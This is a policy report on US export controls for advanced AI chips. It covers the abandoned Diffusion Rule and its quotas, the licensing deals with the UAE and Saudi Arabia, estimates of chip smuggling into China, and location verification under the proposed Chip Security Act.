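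| National status, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 | One company in one country |
| National status, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | One company in one country |

BIS meant the ceilings for national operators to stay about 12 months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models, but it seems to have underestimated how fast those clusters would grow. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, nearly five times the ceiling for that quarter and well above the ceiling for 2027. A campus may not be a single training cluster, but on these figures a national operator would have been more than a year behind.

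Both kinds of operator had to keep windows out of their data centres' server areas and have either roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. They also had to report their chips to BIS twice a year and show that they did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. National operators had to give BIS lists of their customers as well.

### One site in Malaysia, two builders

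Suppose that an American cloud company wanted to install 100,000 H100s in Malaysia. Under universal status, the 7 percent limit means that it would need a total fleet, including the new site, of at least

100,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1.43 million H100e.

About 714,000 of these would have to be in the United States, and about 1.07 million in the United States and its 18 partners together. If the company already had 300,000 H100e in other middle-group countries, the new site would bring that total to 400,000, above the 25 percent limit of 357,000. The company would first have to expand in the United States or the partner countries until its fleet reached 1.6 million.

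The ratios suited very large companies. Google owned roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, so it could have put some 350,000 in Malaysia, seven times the national quota. A neocloud with 200,000 could have put only 14,000 there. It would probably have done best with national status, which had no ratios and was also open to American companies, with some limitations.

Once approved, the American company would have to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to the new site. It could use the data centre to answer customers' requests or train smaller models, but would need permission from BIS to train a frontier model there.

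A Malaysian company with the same plan would need 59 years to get the chips through the small-order exception. Ordinary licences would not be enough either, because the site needed twice as many chips as the national quota allowed. Even if the Malaysian government secured the full doubling of the quota, this one project would use all of it. The remaining route is national status, whose ceiling reached about 100,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025. The company could have filled the site by around then and expanded to 320,000 in 2027.

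On paper, an approved Malaysian company could have built more in Malaysia than all but the largest American companies could. But its approval depended on an arrangement between the Malaysian and US governments, and BIS could revoke the approval if either government withdrew. The company would have needed a separate approval for a second data centre in Thailand. Its allowance would also have stopped growing at the 2027 figure until BIS published a new one, whereas an American company's allowance would have grown with its fleet.

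### The control on model weights

Weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and they are the most valuable part of a finished model. Anyone who has them can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train it. BIS put controls on chips and weights in one rule because neither would work well alone. With limits only on chips, a developer could train a model in Virginia and send its weights to a server anywhere in the world, while a control on weights would not stop a foreign company from buying enough chips to train its own model.

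The rule required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, with a presumption of denial for companies based outside the favoured group. Companies based inside the group could store weights in middle-group countries without a licence if the facility met the security conditions. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights that a company produced abroad on chips under US jurisdiction.

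BIS exempted models whose developers had published the weights, and any closed model less capable than the best published one. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was free to download. It also judged that open models were, for the time being, more useful than dangerous, partly because small companies and independent safety researchers rely on them. The rule put no new restrictions on using a model over a network, so a bank in Brazil could still send questions to the most advanced American model while the weights stayed in a guarded building.

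The control on model weights covered part of the gap left by chip rental. A Chinese developer that rented chips in Johor to train a model above the threshold would have needed a licence to send the weights to China, unless it published them. BIS also warned American cloud providers that they might share the blame if a US subsidiary of a company from outside the favoured group trained a frontier model on their services and sent the weights to its parent.

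But the threshold was high for the Chinese models of the time. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train. Even if every chip had run at its full theoretical speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second, the total would have been

2.788 million × 3,600 × 1,979 trillion ≈ 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations,

a fifth of the threshold. DeepSeek also published the weights of V3. A Chinese company could therefore have trained a similar model on rented chips without needing a licence for the weights.

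BIS wrote that the quota would let middle-group countries develop any model "short of the frontier". A company that obtained a whole national quota, 49,900 H100s, could have reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 12 days at full theoretical speed, or in about a month at 40 percent of that speed. The quota would have kept such a company behind the leading developers, whose clusters were growing quickly, but BIS would have had to rely on licence conditions to keep the company below the threshold.

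### The case for the rule and the case against

BIS argued for the rule after a year of consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies. Its most concrete point was that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. A worldwide licence requirement would let BIS track where chips went and attach conditions. BIS also thought that advanced models could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It argued that keeping the largest clusters and the weights of the most advanced models in low-risk places would give the government time to study each generation of models before more countries could make them.

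BIS wanted some compute to be located abroad. It accepted that American developers might need large clusters there to keep their lead, and that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss. The ratios were a compromise between these aims. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the goal as keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

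The later deals in Southeast Asia partly support the argument about visibility. Indosat's purchase of 2,304 Blackwell chips for INF Tech came to about 5,800 H100e, more than three times the annual limit for small orders. Under the Diffusion Rule, the purchase would have needed a licence or approved status, and BIS could have asked who the tenant was before the chips left. The deal would still have fitted easily within Indonesia's quota.

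Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). A few months later, the new leadership of BIS also opposed it, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The law firm O'Melveny reports that when BIS withdrew the rule, it cited industry concerns about innovation, access to foreign markets, and damage to relations with countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. Partner governments also protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

 

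The diplomatic objection is that the rule ranked Poland and Portugal, both members of NATO, the American-led military alliance, below Ireland, which is not a member.

The value of lost sales depends on who would have reached a limit. At the price reported for Aolani's cluster, a full national quota was worth about $1.4 billion, so an ambitious country could have used it up on one project. The big American cloud companies, as a group, were comfortably within the ratios. Even if the five that own most of the world's AI compute owned all of the compute outside the United States and China, it would make up only about a quarter of their combined fleet, and part of that quarter is in the partner countries. Most of the lost sales would probably have been to local companies without approved status.

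Quotas might also have pushed those companies towards Chinese suppliers, a worry that critics had already raised about the 2022 controls. In the short run, Huawei made too few chips to replace many American ones. Later, countries that could not buy enough American chips would have been a useful market for Huawei. The Trump administration evidently took Huawei seriously as a competitor. Nextgov reports that when the administration dropped the rule, it also issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls.

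### Abandonment and formal removal

The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025 that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It promised a simpler replacement. Meanwhile, the administration negotiated with individual governments, including those in the Gulf.

The rule remained part of federal regulations for another 18 months. BIS sent a rule rescinding parts of it to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew the submission in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the non-enforcement policy in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). Commerce maintained that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion. The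 GAO concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress, because it suspended obligations for a whole industry.

The long interval also cast doubt on an older control. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters into a different section of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026), so exporters asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement too. A year after the announcement that caused the confusion, BIS issued guidance saying that it had not, and that sales to such companies still needed a licence wherever the chips were going (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

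BIS formally removed most of the rule on November 19, 2026, in the same measure that restricted remote access. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, the quotas, several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, two parts survived. One is an exception that lets private companies receive chips to develop, manufacture or store them, which protects supply chains that run through many countries. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The United States therefore keeps jurisdiction over these foreign-made chips wherever they are going, and BIS can add a licence requirement for another country without first extending its jurisdiction there.

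### Whether anyone changed their building plans

There is little public evidence that the rule moved any data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the rule "has never been enforced", so no country's purchases were ever limited by its quota. The rule could still have affected decisions during the four months when companies expected to have to comply. BIS had said that it would count exports against the quotas from January 2025, which gave buyers some reason to reconsider a site, or to order quickly before others used up the allowance.

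The broad figures show no interruption. Malaysia's data centres kept growing fast through 2025, although developers had planned some of the sites years earlier. Most new AI compute still went to the United States a year after Washington abandoned the rule. American companies were already building mostly at home, as the ratios would have required.

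## The Gulf: AI chips licensed in return for conditions

After abandoning the Diffusion Rule and its quotas, the Trump administration negotiated chip exports one country at a time. Its most detailed public agreement is with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which gets American AI chips in return for security controls, limits on who may use the chips, and investment in the United States. Saudi Arabia has its own AI partnership with the United States and a first chip licence.

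Unlike Malaysia, both countries needed US permission to import AI chips, so American officials could ask for conditions in return. From May 2025, BIS enforced its licence requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. One of those groups was D:4, which covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology and included the UAE.

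### The terms of May 2025

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42.

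American companies would operate the data centres, and the two governments reserved the compute for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. The governments also promised to tighten providers' checks on their customers. These terms went further than BIS's earlier licences for foreign data centres, which did not restrict who could rent the chips. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

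Under the investment condition, the UAE must "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The commitment supports a plan for $1.4 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States over ten years. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi reportedly costs $30 billion. At that price, the full campus would cost $150 billion, and matching it in America would cost about another $150 billion, or 11 percent of the $1.4 trillion.

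It is unclear how much extra compute the United States gets from this. The White House did not specify whether a minority stake in a large American data centre counts in full. Emirati money could also replace another investor's in a project that would have gone ahead anyway.

### Chips promised and chips licensed

In May 2025, MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* cited reports of a pending deal for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, but the official announcements gave no such figure.

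The Commerce Department approved far fewer chips six months later. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) dates the decision to November 19, 2025. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department called rigorous but did not list. BIS was still discussing the requirements with the companies when it announced the approvals.

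G42's allowance was 7 percent of one year's chips under the reported deal. If a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, like Nvidia's similar B200, the allowance comes to

35,000 × 2.5 = 87,500 H100e,

almost the same as the cluster that ByteDance planned to rent in Malaysia, and about 5 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. It was also a ceiling on purchases, and says nothing about how many chips arrived.

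The approvals mattered mainly as a precedent. A Middle East Institute memo, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), treats them as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy" that took shape during Trump's visit to the Gulf. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the UAE's ambassador linked the decision to Emirati investments in American data centres, energy systems and chip factories.

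### The July 2026 rule

BIS replaced most of this case-by-case licensing for the UAE on July 10, 2026. It published the new arrangement in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), without public consultation, as the Export Control Reform Act allows. BIS moved the UAE from group D:4 to A:5, a group of close partners that does not include Saudi Arabia. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the UAE is the only member of A:5 outside the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate their export controls.

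Leaving D:4 would normally have ended the chip licence requirement for most buyers in the UAE, but BIS kept it and exempted a list of recipients.

| Recipient in the UAE | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No licence, but their approval is temporary |
| Listed US companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No licence |
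| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Licence, with a promise of favourable review |
| Other companies | Licence, unless BIS approves them |

An exporter can use the exemption only if the recipient and all end users are approved. Government agencies are approved, but their approval does not cover state-owned companies, so G42 needed its own entry on the list. Controls on dangerous uses and blacklisted users still apply to everyone on the list.

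As a condition of their approvals, G42 and Core42 must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their status. The law firm Steptoe, in *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, reads the rule as ending their approval automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS is using nationality here to bring foreign companies under American law, whereas it had used headquarters tests to keep Chinese companies out.

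BIS expected the whole rule, which also covers military and energy goods, to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year. But one application can cover tens of thousands of chips, and each application gave officials a chance to object. Licences for G42 had been contentious, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new arrangement leaves no room for that debate inside the administration.

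### The campus, stage by stage

The first phase of the campus is a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Construction began in 2025. In December 2026 G42's data centre subsidiary, Khazna, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Testing of the equipment before the buildings enter service was only beginning. Khazna was also about to hand over a 100 MW data centre in the emirate of Ajman, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026).

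Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank Rand, estimated that 5 GW could support up to 2.5 million B200 chips (quoted in The National, 2025). That is 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, which can be used to work out roughly how many chips each stage could support.

| Part of the campus | MW | B200 chips it could power | H100e | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
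| First two buildings | 200 | 100,000 | 250,000 | Built, entering commissioning |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | Next phase mobilising |
| Rest of the campus | 4,000 | 2,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Planned |

The full campus would hold about 6.25 million H100e, slightly more than the five leading American developers together were using at the end of 2025. Those developers will have much more by the time the campus is finished. The first two buildings would hold about a seventh of what OpenAI was using at that date in 2025. These figures are capacities, and the buildings may take months to fill with chips.

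### The war and the revised plan

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later Amazon said it could not reactivate some sites in the two countries, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026).

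Stargate UAE was a potential target too. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened the project and showed its supposed location on a map. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war.

Emirati officials then began to revise the project, six people told Reuters in a report carried by The Straits Times. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. Construction of the first phase would continue with some added protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned but that the project's details were under continuous review. Nobody had published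 a new master plan or its cost.

Spreading the project across several sites would make it harder for one attack to disable all of it. Separate sites can answer users' requests almost as well as a single site, but they are less suited to training one large model. Sites within the UAE would be close enough that fast links could make joint training possible, at extra expense.

Saudi Arabia faces similar dangers. The Irish Times' *Houthis strike landmark skyscraper in Saudi Arabia's capital* (2026) describes repeated attacks on the kingdom in late 2026 by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed militia in Yemen. Humain is still expanding, with more than 6 GW of capacity planned, and says the work is on schedule, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* ("Gulf data centre projects go ahead despite the risks of war", 2026).

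### What the hosts have gained

The UAE stands to host a lot more compute, but its own companies will control only part of it. G42's original allowance of 35,000 chips would need about 70 MW, roughly a third of the power in the first two buildings. The July rule lets G42 buy more without a licence, but American companies can do the same. The original agreement also had American companies operate the campus. If G42 becomes an American company to keep its approval, even the chips it owns will belong to a firm under more direct US authority.

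Humain's latest expansion shows a similar division. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain ordered another 84 MW of Nvidia computing in October 2026, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer. Humain would own or operate the capacity and earn the rent, while the customer would decide what to run on most of it.

Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said Stargate UAE would have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. But an office in Dubai can already use an American model hosted in a European data centre. Local hosting keeps sensitive data in the country and makes responses slightly faster. It does not give the customer the model's weights or the skill to build a successor.

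Training a frontier model is a harder goal, mainly because of the research and development needed before the final training run. G42's first 35,000 chips are enough for the run itself. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling weights, in about 17 days. But OpenAI's research and development used half its compute, or roughly 870,000 H100e at the end of 2025, which is ten times G42's allowance. A company in Abu Dhabi would also need experienced researchers and good training data. The new campus cannot have produced a frontier model yet, since its first buildings were only starting commissioning in December 2026.

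### Whether the Gulf is a good place to build

The case for building in the Gulf is that a frontier data centre needs a huge supply of electricity and tens of billions of dollars, and the UAE offers both, along with desert land. The Commerce Department said that the campus would draw on nuclear, solar and gas power and could serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres. By accepting the offer, the United States gets American operators, customer checks and matching investment at home. Gulf governments might otherwise spend their money on Chinese technology.

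Each of these advantages has limits. The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), so the country would have to expand its supply greatly. Capital is limited too. Humain plans 6 GW, but the initial $2.5 billion it wants to raise from Saudi and foreign investors would pay for about 80 MW at Stargate UAE's reported price. Distance to users matters little for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer.

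The threat that the Gulf states would turn to China was also weaker than it sounds, at least in the short run, because Huawei had few chips to spare for foreign buyers. Washington could therefore ask for strict terms. The Gulf states have few other places to buy at this scale, and Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, describes their plans as a huge bet on Nvidia.

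Critics worry that the governments of the UAE and Saudi Arabia could use this capacity for surveillance or repression, since both countries have hereditary rulers whom voters cannot remove. The July rule adds to this concern because it lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced chips without a licence. Preventing surveillance was one of BIS's own reasons for the 2022 controls on China.

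Supporters can reply that American companies will operate the campus and that the UAE has promised to prevent diversion. An operator can cut off a customer that breaks the rules, and the US government can stop sales of new chips and spare parts. These are real safeguards against a Chinese tenant, but they are weaker against the host government, which is itself an approved recipient and commands the local police and soldiers. If relations broke down, the US could not easily remove a gigawatt of servers, although the host might struggle to keep them running for long.

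Some critics also doubt that Washington will use its leverage impartially. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected to the July rule, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, which she called "the Trump crypto company". She also cited reported concerns about diversion to China. BIS gave military and commercial reasons for the rule, and the allegation does not show that the stake influenced it. But the allegation makes independent checks on the chips more important, because part of the bargain depends on officials being willing to withdraw an approval.

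The war has made the risk of physical attack the most concrete objection to placing AI chips in the Gulf. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that the conflict was an "economic earthquake" for states that had marketed themselves as safe havens. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports a forum's view that major companies "aren't going to walk away", and the finished buildings in Abu Dhabi support that view so far. Stronger defences and separate sites can reduce the danger, but they also reduce the savings from cheap power. Amazon's losses suggest that the United States should be cautious about relying on the Gulf for compute that it could not quickly replace. The risk is easier to accept for serving customers in the region, because a company can move their requests to another data centre if one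 goes offline.

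## Checking where a chip is: location verification

BIS can approve where a chip goes, but it has few ways to find out where the chip is a year later. Chips sold lawfully to a buyer in Malaysia can end up in China in breach of US rules, and BIS may learn of it only from a tip-off or an inspection. Location verification is meant to solve this with technical checks of which country or region a chip is in. In December 2026 Congress was close to requiring companies to track the AI chips they export.

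### How many chips reach China illegally

*Diversion and resale* (2026) explains how Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China through 2025. Epoch AI combined the results of two methods, giving more weight to the first.

The first method starts with the almost 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips described in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI discounts this figure because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up, assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling has been discovered. For the second method, Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of vendors in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

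| Estimate, through 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90 percent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |

ChinaTalk took an existing estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and ran a simulation for 2025. Its median was initially 240,000 H100 equivalents. It rose to 312,000 after American prosecutors charged people linked to the server maker Super Micro with a $2.5 billion smuggling scheme.

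The two totals differ mainly because Epoch AI and ChinaTalk assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI counts about 23 percent more chips than ChinaTalk but 47 percent more compute, because it thinks more of the chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwells. Both totals draw on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, so they are not independent. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but described the data as patchy and probably unreliable.

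According to Epoch AI, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, because the exporter has a reason to disguise the goods, while the importer has much less reason to, since selling restricted American chips is legal inside China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. Customs figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit, so the gap is supporting evidence of smuggling but can't establish how many chips were smuggled.

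The biggest unknown is still what share of smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI puts the detection rate between 10 and 80 percent, so the diversion estimate can vary eightfold. A reliable way to locate chips would therefore improve the estimates as well as enforcement.

### Why inspections miss chips

Two cases account for about 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of diversions, and both show the limits of ordinary inspection. In one, Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage or somewhere else, and counting the chips in a building doesn't show which.

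In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to show inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors switch equipment on and look for signs of tampering. It also proposes random return requests, in which BIS picks a serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A chip already in China would be hard to return in time.

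In-person checks require staff, and BIS has few. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says a crackdown on smuggling is almost impossible with the agency's resources. An automatic check could cover many more chips and show inspectors where to go.

### Locating a chip by its response time

The automatic method uses the speed of light. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message to the chip over the internet and times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

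300 × *t* ÷ 2 = 150*t* kilometres.

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives a reply 10 milliseconds later. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. It is therefore outside mainland China, since even Hainan, the island province in China's far south, is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, and the mainland is farther still. The chip could be in Johor, Jakarta or Bangkok, but it doesn't matter which if the aim is only to show that it isn't in mainland China. A chip in Shanghai, roughly 4,000 kilometres away, would need at least about 27 milliseconds to reply on any network.

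Real networks are slower than this limit because light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its full speed, cables rarely follow a straight line, and equipment along the way adds delay. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a study of how to check where websites are hosted, estimates that the edges of the network alone add about 5 milliseconds. Extra delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A slow network therefore can't make a chip in China pass the check, but it can stop an honest owner from proving that a chip is elsewhere.

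If a server in Singapore checked a chip in Jakarta, about 900 kilometres away, the reply would take about 9 milliseconds through perfectly straight fibre, and delays at the edges of the network would bring this to 14. At the speed of light, a signal could travel 2,100 kilometres each way in that time, so the chip could also be in Hainan, in China. A server in Jakarta that received a reply after 5 milliseconds would place the chip within 750 kilometres. The method therefore needs landmark servers near the data centres it checks.

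Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be inside all of the circles. The 2016 study places three servers around the claimed location and also times messages between them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the same approach for AI chips and notes that turning a delay into a distance is technically difficult. Locations near the Chinese border are the hardest to verify. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the border, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule China out. Chips in northern Vietnam would probably need inspections as well.

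### How a chip proves its identity

A quick reply is useful only if it comes from the right chip. Otherwise a smuggler could leave another computer in Malaysia to answer for chips that had gone to China. Each chip therefore needs a unique secret key, stored where its owner can't copy it. The server sends a random number, the chip uses its key to calculate a response, and the server checks that only that key could have produced it. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't replay an old response. The calculation also has to be fast, since the time it takes counts towards the delay.

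Advanced AI chips already contain such keys, which customers use to confirm that their hardware is genuine. According to Avellar and Grunewald, manufacturers could add the location check by updating the firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. The highest figure, $12.5 million, is half a percent of the price of the cluster that ByteDance planned in Malaysia.

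### Prototypes and Nvidia's software

Location verification has reached the demonstration stage. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia demonstrated its own privately in 2025. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) describes Nvidia's version as an optional update that could indicate which country a chip is operating in. It measures network delay instead of using satellite positioning, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, and was due to appear first on Blackwell chips.

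Nvidia markets the software, called Fleet Intelligence, as a tool for managing data centres. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that customers install it to monitor the "health, integrity, and inventory" of their chips. It is a weak control on smuggling, because an owner who plans to divert chips will not install it. These demonstrations show that the method works when the owner cooperates, but not how often it would give false alarms across a million chips or how well it would stand up to an owner trying to defeat it.

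A determined owner could interfere with the network connection to distort the timing, or attack the landmark servers. More servers, better protection for them and a record of where each chip should be would make this harder. The method also can't track chips in transit, because a chip in a crate has no power or network connection. Smugglers who divert a shipment before anyone installs the chips can avoid ever connecting them to the servers.

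A chip that doesn't reply to a location check may be in China, in a warehouse or broken. Engineers at an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of their Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, a cluster of 36,000 chips would lose about 160 a year to ordinary faults, so a few missing replies would be weak evidence of smuggling. If 10,000 chips stopped replying, BIS would have good reason to send an inspector. The check could be useful against schemes as large as those alleged at Megaspeed and Super Micro, even if it missed small smugglers.

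### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In June Huizenga offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

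*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a country under a US arms embargo. The department could accept response-time checks, regular audits at the data centre, sworn confirmations from American-headquartered companies that keep continuous control of their chips, or other adequate methods that it approves.

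Under the option for American companies, Commerce could exempt most of the chips abroad from response-time checks, because five of these companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute. It could then concentrate on foreign owners and smaller cloud providers. The requirement would do little about chips already abroad unless their owners moved them again.

The amendment does not direct Commerce to require kill switches (which let someone disable a chip remotely), geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or location checks that need new hardware. Commerce could waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness.

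Some supporters of tracking think the bill has become too weak. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the original deadline was 180 days and that "periodic" audits need not be random, so owners might have time to prepare. The version the House committee passed also required the final regulations to include a duty to report suspicious chips, while the June amendment only permits it.

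Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3, 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the bill and two other chip bills to the defence bill, which was the last approval they needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text released on December 8 requires businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. The negotiators may have changed some details since June.

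### Objections from industry and from China

Chip makers argue that the technology isn't ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia staff told him otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's demonstrations support his claim that the basic function is possible. The association's point about testing is stronger, because a tool for cooperative customers is easier to build than one that must work against smugglers.

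Nvidia also says that its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the text rules out any requirement for a kill switch, which answers the most alarming version of the objection. Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues more narrowly that any new location feature could give attackers another way in. A feature that only answers a timed message with a key the chip already has adds much less risk than one that collects data about the owner's work.

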